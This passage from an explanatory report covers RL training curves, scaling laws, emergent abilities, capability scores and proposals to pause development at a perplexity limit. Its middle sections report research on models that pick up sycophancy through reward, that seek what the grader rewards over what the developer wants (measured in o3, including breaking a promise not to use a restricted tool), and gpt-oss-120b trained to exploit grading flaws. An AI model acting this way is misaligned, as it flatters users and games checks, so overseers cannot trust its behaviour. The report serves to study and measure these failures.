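A fitted curve can show whether a change to the training method raises the ceiling or only gets the model there sooner. Khatri and colleagues raised the fitted ceiling of a baseline method from 0.52 to 0.61 by using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer. The software that generates answers and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the higher precision reduced this mismatch. The choice of loss function, which determines how strongly each scored attempt changes the model, also had a large effect on the ceiling.

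Larger batches and longer answers also raised it but slowed early progress. A model allowed 32,000 tokens per answer started behind one limited to 14,000 but eventually overtook it. Model size also mattered, since the larger model, Scout, surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth as much RL compute.

Other choices mainly affected speed. When the model generated new answers continuously, without waiting for each training step to finish, it reached about the same ceiling sooner. How scores were rescaled made little difference to the ceiling or the speed.

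A data curriculum that dropped problems the model already solved at least 90 percent of the time raised the fitted ceiling, even though the paper's summary lists the curriculum among the choices that mainly affect speed. When Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into one recipe and then reversed them one at a time, most versions reached a similar ceiling. Within that recipe, even the precision fix made little difference to the smaller model. The effect of a choice on the ceiling therefore depends on the rest of the recipe, so a developer can't simply add up gains measured separately.

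### Why the ceiling is hard to see early

Well below the midpoint, the curve is approximately

$$R_C \approx R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{C_{mid}^{B}}\,C^{B}$$

The ceiling and the midpoint appear only in a single ratio, so a high ceiling with a late midpoint looks the same as a low ceiling with an early one. For example, if two runs start at 20 percent with B = 2, a run with a ceiling of 60 percent and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours looks the same as one with a ceiling of 70 percent and a midpoint of about 11,200 GPU-hours.

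| GPU-hours | Pass rate, ceiling 60% | Pass rate, ceiling 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 21.5% | 21.6% |
| 5,000 | 28.0% | 28.3% |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 42.2% |
| 100,000 | 59.6% | 69.4% |

After 5,000 hours, the runs differ by 0.3 points, which is comparable to the chance error in grading 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems. In practice B is also unknown, which makes the ceiling even harder to estimate. Khatri and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they compared the speed of similar recipes. They first set every recipe's ceiling to the same average value and then refitted B, so that a difference in one parameter wouldn't be mistaken for a difference in the other.

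The fitted ceiling also varies between repeated runs, with an error margin of about 0.02 based on three runs of the full recipe. The increase from 0.52 to 0.61 is well outside that margin, but a recipe whose fitted ceiling is 0.01 higher may not be better.

### How training spreads a trait

A pass rate measures how often the model succeeds but not which habits it picks up during training. In the network experiments, cheating spread between agents because they saw each other's work. Within a single model, a habit can spread because it tends to appear in the answers that training reinforces.

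Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be a score for how much of some trait an answer shows, such as 1 if it agrees with a suggestion from the user and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level T is the average of s over all the answers that the model might give, weighted by their probabilities. The weight ω is an answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in the trait level is then

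$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

This is the Price equation. Its first term, selection, is the covariance between the weight and the trait, and it is positive if the answers that became more likely show more of the trait than average. The second term, transmission, is the contribution from changes in the score of the same answer. It is zero for any trait scored from the text alone, such as agreement with the user, because the same text gets the same score whichever version of the model wrote it.

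As an example, suppose that a training step makes every correct answer 1.2 times as likely and every wrong answer 0.8 times as likely:

| Type of answer | Probability before | ω | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, agrees with the user (s = 1) | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| Correct, disagrees (s = 0) | 0.20 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Wrong, agrees (s = 1) | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Wrong, disagrees (s = 0) | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

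The trait level rises from 0.40 to 0.44. The covariance of ω and s gives the same increase of 0.04, which is the average of ωs (0.44) minus the product of the averages of ω (1) and s (0.40). The grader rewarded only correctness, but agreement rose because agreeing answers were more often correct. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. If the users' suggestions had usually been wrong, agreement would have fallen.

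Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt contained a suggested answer, and the suggestions were right between 10 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers measured sycophancy by changing one wrong suggestion to another and recording how far the model's answers followed. The covariances, summed over 100 training steps, closely matched the measured changes.

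That match was expected because the equation is an identity. It follows from the definitions of T and ω and would hold for any training step, even a random one. The experiment shows that a sample of answers is enough to estimate the covariance, which is useful for monitoring. But calculating ω requires the model's probabilities after the step, so the equation can't forecast the effect of a step that hasn't happened yet. The experiments also didn't test the transmission term. When the researchers tracked features inside the model, they froze the layers that determined those features, which made the term zero.

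A forecast needs a rule for ω. In the simplest rule, an answer's weight depends only on its reward, as in the table, so a developer could measure the covariance between reward and trait before training starts. But in a neural network, a step that reinforces one answer also changes the probabilities of similar answers to other questions, and a useful theory has to predict how far that effect extends.

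### Varied training and reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines which training pressures make a trait more common. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies those pressures, and the researchers report verifying it across RL pipelines and models.

An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, examines one possible pressure, the variety of training environments. It hypothesizes that more varied training makes a model more likely to seek reward, meaning to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The post's toy model divides attempts at a task into those that reason about the reward and those that rely on task-specific skills. Each approach starts at some skill level, improves with practice at some rate, and transfers to other environments to some degree.

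To see the effect of transfer, suppose a model practices two strategies for 1,000 rounds each. With a single environment, both get all 1,000 rounds there. With 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets 10 rounds. A general strategy also gets 10 rounds in each environment, but if a round elsewhere counts a tenth as much as a local one, the other 990 rounds add the equivalent of 99. The general strategy then has about eleven times as much effective practice in that environment as the local trick, although the total amount of training is the same.

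In the toy model, this produces a critical number of environments above which reward-seeking dominates. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic plot. The result depends on two assumptions, that reasoning about the reward brings an advantage on average and that it transfers at least as well as task-specific skills. The post supports the result only with derivations and simulations, and proposes experiments on trained language models as the next step. It also describes some of its simplifications as unrealistic, such as the assumption that getting better at a task never helps the reward-seeking approach to the same task.

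Another difficulty, raised in a reader's comment on the post, is that arithmetic also transfers between environments but has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training may therefore favor general skills of every kind, including those developers want, and the argument from transfer alone doesn't establish which of them will become dominant.

### What happened in o3

To find out whether RL makes a model seek reward, researchers need to separate a model that wants to please its grader from one that wants to help its user, since both behave the same way when grader and user agree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, did this by training two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in Python) while the developer prefers ordinary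 loops. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The grader gap is

$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where rate_f is how often the model's code shows feature f, here list comprehensions. G_f means that the grader prefers f, and D_¬f means that the developer prefers the opposite. If the first copy uses list comprehensions 70 percent of the time and the second 40 percent, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favor. A model that sided with the developer would have a negative gap. Using two copies cancels any general liking for list comprehensions.

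Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several stages of one RL run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late stages. When the documents put two other authorities in conflict, such as the user and the developer, the gap stayed fairly flat and near zero, so the model hadn't just become more obedient to everyone. At the late stage, the model's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

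The measure also worked on models with known habits. Training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its grading raised the model's average gap from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed much less for a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned such exploits less thoroughly.

These results are consistent with RL selecting for reward-seeking, but they don't test the prediction about variety. Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later stages of a single run, which changed the amount of training but not its variety. The Price equation can't show whether the prediction is right either, because it is compatible with a rise, a fall or no change. It also doesn't apply directly to the grader gap, which the researchers measured only after a further round of training on the invented documents.

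The rise may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, which would fit the prediction about variety, but o3 and Olmo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that. A direct test would train copies of one model with the same total compute, some on ten environments and others on a thousand, and compare their grader gaps.

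## From loss to ability, and single scores for capability

A developer can forecast a large model's loss to within about one percent and still not know whether the model will be able to do a particular task. One reason is that the loss is an average over all the tokens in a text. Suppose one token in twenty requires arithmetic. If training lowers the loss on those tokens by 0.2, the overall loss falls by 0.01, and each correct digit becomes about 22 percent more probable. But the overall loss would fall by the same amount if the model got very slightly better at everything else and learned no arithmetic.

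### Small gains and sudden jumps

Many useful tasks also take several steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it completes a task of k steps with probability

$$S = p^k$$

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 5-step task | Success on a 20-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
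| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 97.5% | 88% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

The error rate at least halves from each row to the next, so the models improve steadily. On the 20-step task, though, success stays near zero for two rows and then rises from 1 to 60 percent over the next three. Someone who tested only the two weakest models would probably conclude that language models can't do the 20-step task.

In principle, a forecaster can avoid the surprise by measuring p on small models, extrapolating it and raising it to the power k. But raising p to a power magnifies any error in it. If the true p is 95 percent, a forecast that is off by one percentage point gives a success rate of 29 or 44 percent on the 20-step task instead of 36.

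Even the correct average p may give the wrong completion rate. If a model gets every step right on half of the tasks and 80 percent of the steps right on the other half, its average is 90 percent, but it completes 51 percent of 20-step tasks instead of the 12 percent that the formula predicts. This is the same Jensen bias as for the agents who misread a signal, but it is much larger because p^20 is so strongly curved. An agent that notices and corrects its own mistakes will also do better than the formula predicts.

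### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities, such as multi-step reasoning, that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarizes their definition of an emergent ability as one on which models do no better than chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. If such abilities exist, researchers cannot predict them from tests of smaller models.

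Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for an answer with 19 of 20 digits correct, so it behaves like the last column of the table. With scores that gave partial credit, the curves were mostly smooth.

A pass mark has the same effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a hidden score that grows with the logarithm of a model's scale s:

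$$z = a\log s + b$$

If a model passes whenever z is above some threshold, its result jumps from fail to pass at one scale, even though z changes gradually.

The way a task is scored can create a jump in measured ability, but it doesn't seem to explain every jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, argues that performance on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-English translation, remains discontinuous. It also questions how Schaeffer and colleagues decided what counts as a jump. Under their measure, four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent get an emergence score of only 8.5, which is the total rise of 85 points divided by the median step of 10. That is below the threshold for emergence, even though the last step is 70 points.

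*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) related performance to pretraining loss instead of model size. On the multiple-choice exams MMLU and C-Eval, accuracy began to improve only when the loss fell below a certain value. Two continuous measures showed the same threshold: the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities.

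A threshold in loss is convenient for a forecaster because a scaling law can predict a planned model's loss. But researchers can locate the threshold only after some model has crossed it. The exam format may also contribute to the threshold. A model that knows some of the answers but hasn't learned to choose between lettered options would score like a model that knows none of them, even on a continuous measure.

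Random variation between training runs can also produce jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that learned addition differed only in their random seeds, yet their results on longer numbers fell into two clusters. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous score, the highest loss on any single token. A developer who trains one model of each size may therefore see a jump when one run lands in the better cluster by chance. The share of successful runs could still change gradually with size, much as the mix of outcomes among groups of agents was easier to predict than one group's outcome.

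*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous statistics, including word length and vocabulary. Pass/fail scoring can't have caused these jumps, but word length doesn't really measure ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed for some genuine jumps, so the later findings narrow their claim but don't overturn it. For a forecaster, whether a jump is genuine matters less than whether some smoothly changing quantity can be used to predict it. A company whose customers need all 20 steps to be right will see a sudden change in what its product can do, whether or not the jump is genuine.

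### How often a simple law holds

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie et al., 2025) examines how often such a warning exists. It reanalyzes results from two earlier projects that tested language models of many sizes on a range of tasks. Performance closely followed a simple linear law in only 39 percent of cases. In the others, it rose and fell, jumped, or showed no trend.

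A law that held in one experiment could fail when the pretraining text, the text used to measure the loss, or the task changed, so a developer who confirms it for one task learns little about the next. A lower loss also did not always mean better performance. Lourie and colleagues point out that the two projects may share biases and that better methods could raise the 39 percent success rate.

### One number for each model

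Averaging over many tasks can hide such irregularities, and this is one attraction of giving each model a single score. The two best-known scores share a formula from the theory of school tests. It gives the probability that a model with ability C succeeds at a task of difficulty D:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

This is the same S-shaped logistic curve that described agents' choices, except that the difference between ability and difficulty replaces the pull from other agents. The number a sets the steepness of the curve.

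METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, measures difficulty by the time t that a task takes a skilled person. If D is the logarithm of t and C is the logarithm of a time h, the formula becomes

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^a}$$

The model succeeds half the time when t equals h, so METR calls h the model's 50 percent time horizon. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's creators, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, not how long the model can keep working.

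With *a* = 1, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours succeeds at 80 percent of 1-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is therefore 1 hour. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* notes that many real tasks need the higher reliability and that the 80 percent horizon has also grown exponentially. The two horizons grow at the same rate only if *a* stays constant, so a forecast for one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

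Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't require data on how long tasks take humans. It uses a large table of benchmark scores to estimate every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together. This works even if most models have taken only some of the tests, according to the reference entry *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. It also avoids relying on any one benchmark, which is useful because benchmarks quickly become too easy to distinguish the best models. On the MMLU exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent, GPT-4 86.4 percent and GPT-4.1 90.2 percent. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5 percent of the exam's questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93 percent without cheating.

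The formula uses only the difference C − D, so the units of the index are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At the recent pace of about 16.6 points a year, that interval spans about five months of progress.

The best argument for a single score is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that three factors explained about 97 percent of the variation in benchmark scores among public models, and the first alone explained about 80 percent. However, most of that variation is between weak models and strong ones, so a factor that separates a small model from a large one may not help much in comparing two leading models.

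Another problem with time horizons is the shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) acknowledges that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people 8 hours or less. Suppose a newer model succeeds at 90 percent of 8-hour tasks. Its horizon is then 72 hours if a = 1, but 185 hours if a = 0.7. The data cannot show which estimate is right, because they include no tasks that long. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

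### Different jobs, one score

The score also has to work for different kinds of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well the company's agents did research work on their own. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Using the 46 percent figure for both kinds of task would underestimate success on the first by 33 points and overestimate it on the second by 21.

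The odds of success are nearly 4 to 1 for monitoring and 1 to 3 for the serving code, so the first are about 11 times the second. In the time-horizon formula with a = 1, that gap would require serving tasks to take people 11 times as long as monitoring tasks. If both kinds took two to four hours, the difference in length could explain a factor of two at most. The time a task takes a person is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for AI when the kinds of work differ.

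The ECI's formula could fit the same figures by giving serving code a higher difficulty, which would be reasonable if serving code were harder for every model. A single score fails when one model beats another at monitoring but loses to it at serving code, and results from one company's agents can't show whether that happens.

### Growth rates that changed

People usually forecast future models by extending a straight line through past scores, but the slope of that line has changed more than once. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to grow about 90 percent faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began to grow about 40 percent faster in October 2024. Epoch AI links these accelerations to reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning. In a comparison of several capability measures, it found no acceleration on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning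 problems.

Someone tracking only pretraining loss would have missed the acceleration of 2024, because the loss did not start falling faster until February 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, which OpenAI published in November 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that February and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that pretraining had changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training.

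The size of the recent change is uncertain. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly a measurement artifact, and OpenAI concedes that it had little held-out text. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the result.

Anthropic's models have also been improving faster. METR's investigators spent 11 weeks examining internal data, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2024–25. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyze the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic redacted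 most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

A factor of two in the growth rate is a large error for an exponential forecast. If time horizons double every six months, they grow fourfold in a year, but at twice that pace they grow sixteenfold. The factor also depends on the formula used to calculate the score. Changing the units of the index doesn't affect the factor, but replacing the logistic curve with another would change the spacing between models and could make the acceleration look larger or smaller.

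Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, extends the result with a reduced model of research itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the idea that capability depends on both computing power and better methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, doubling overall progress requires methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Research on methods needs both labor and computing power for experiments:

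$$\text{research output} \propto (\text{labor})^{1/2}\,(\text{experiment compute})^{1/2}$$

With the same computing power, producing two to three times the output takes four to nine times the labor. Cotra raises the labor estimate to about ten times because good ideas become harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. If the speed-up keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation predicts superintelligence within a year, far sooner than most outside researchers had projected.

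The exponents of one half are assumptions, and the answer is sensitive to them. If labor had an exponent of 0.7, the same increase in output would take only 2.7 to 4.8 times the labor. Agreement with the staff's own estimates is weak support, since people often misjudge their own productivity. METR measured a change in the growth rate, but a forecast of how it will change next depends on a model of research that nobody has yet tested on held-out data.

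### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI wants to use one of these numbers, perplexity, to decide when development should pause. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it had two equally likely choices. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's private code, a perplexity of 2.7. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1.

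In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that society should limit how far superintelligence exceeds people, and that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes (2026) considered their proposal a fancy way of describing no limits at all.

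Perplexity has advantages as the basis for a limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that it has remained informative while many benchmarks became obsolete. Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on perplexity also takes account of more efficient training methods. And because scaling laws predict loss well, a developer could tell before an expensive run whether the model was likely to cross the limit.

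Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-author of the 2020 study of scaling laws, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists them:

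- Loss doesn't register gains from reinforcement learning.
- Developers can change the figure through the way they train a model or format the test.
- A limit on loss would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

The scores that Kaplan published come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to the reference entry *Epoch AI*, these scores are not directly comparable with the public ECI scores.

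| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan's third point is harder to verify, although the growth of reward-seeking during o3's training gives some reason to take it seriously.

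Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Company evaluators and independent testers would help check these measures. His approach is closer to Pachocki's proposal than it may seem from the exchange, because Pachocki also wanted other measurements and had already said that neglecting later training was a weakness.

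Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Using 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and the log-perplexity of its underlying pretrained model. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models. The 95 percent interval for that share is 35 to 75 percent.

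On this estimate, a limit would at most halve the rate of progress. But the models come from a period without a limit, when developers could improve pretraining and later stages together. Under a limit, developers would put more money and talent into reinforcement learning, and progress could be faster than Ivanov's figure. Progress could also be slower if further gains need better pretrained models, which would be true if the ceilings of the saturating curves for reinforcement learning depend on the starting model.

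Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think existing pretrained models may already be good enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. Their *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) also shows how easily a developer could manipulate the measure. A model that never writes the letter Z gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite no matter how capable it is. An auditor would catch this but might miss subtler manipulation.

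They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then improve very quickly once it ended. They support the proposal anyway, because even a temporary delay gives people more time and developers could amend the standard later. They think an outside party could fairly easily build a shared test set. Each company currently measures loss on its own code, so one can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their levels.

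Pachocki also lists the unknown floor of the loss, the lowest value it can reach, as a problem. He expects the next major gain in capability at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. If the floor on OpenAI's code is 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38 percent of the loss that training could still eliminate. If the floor is 0.3, the same step removes only 13 percent. Researchers could estimate the floor by fitting the loss formula to smaller runs on the same code. But the two fits to the Chinchilla data gave floors of 1.69 and 1.82, and that gap is about twice the size of the step from 0.76 to 0.70.
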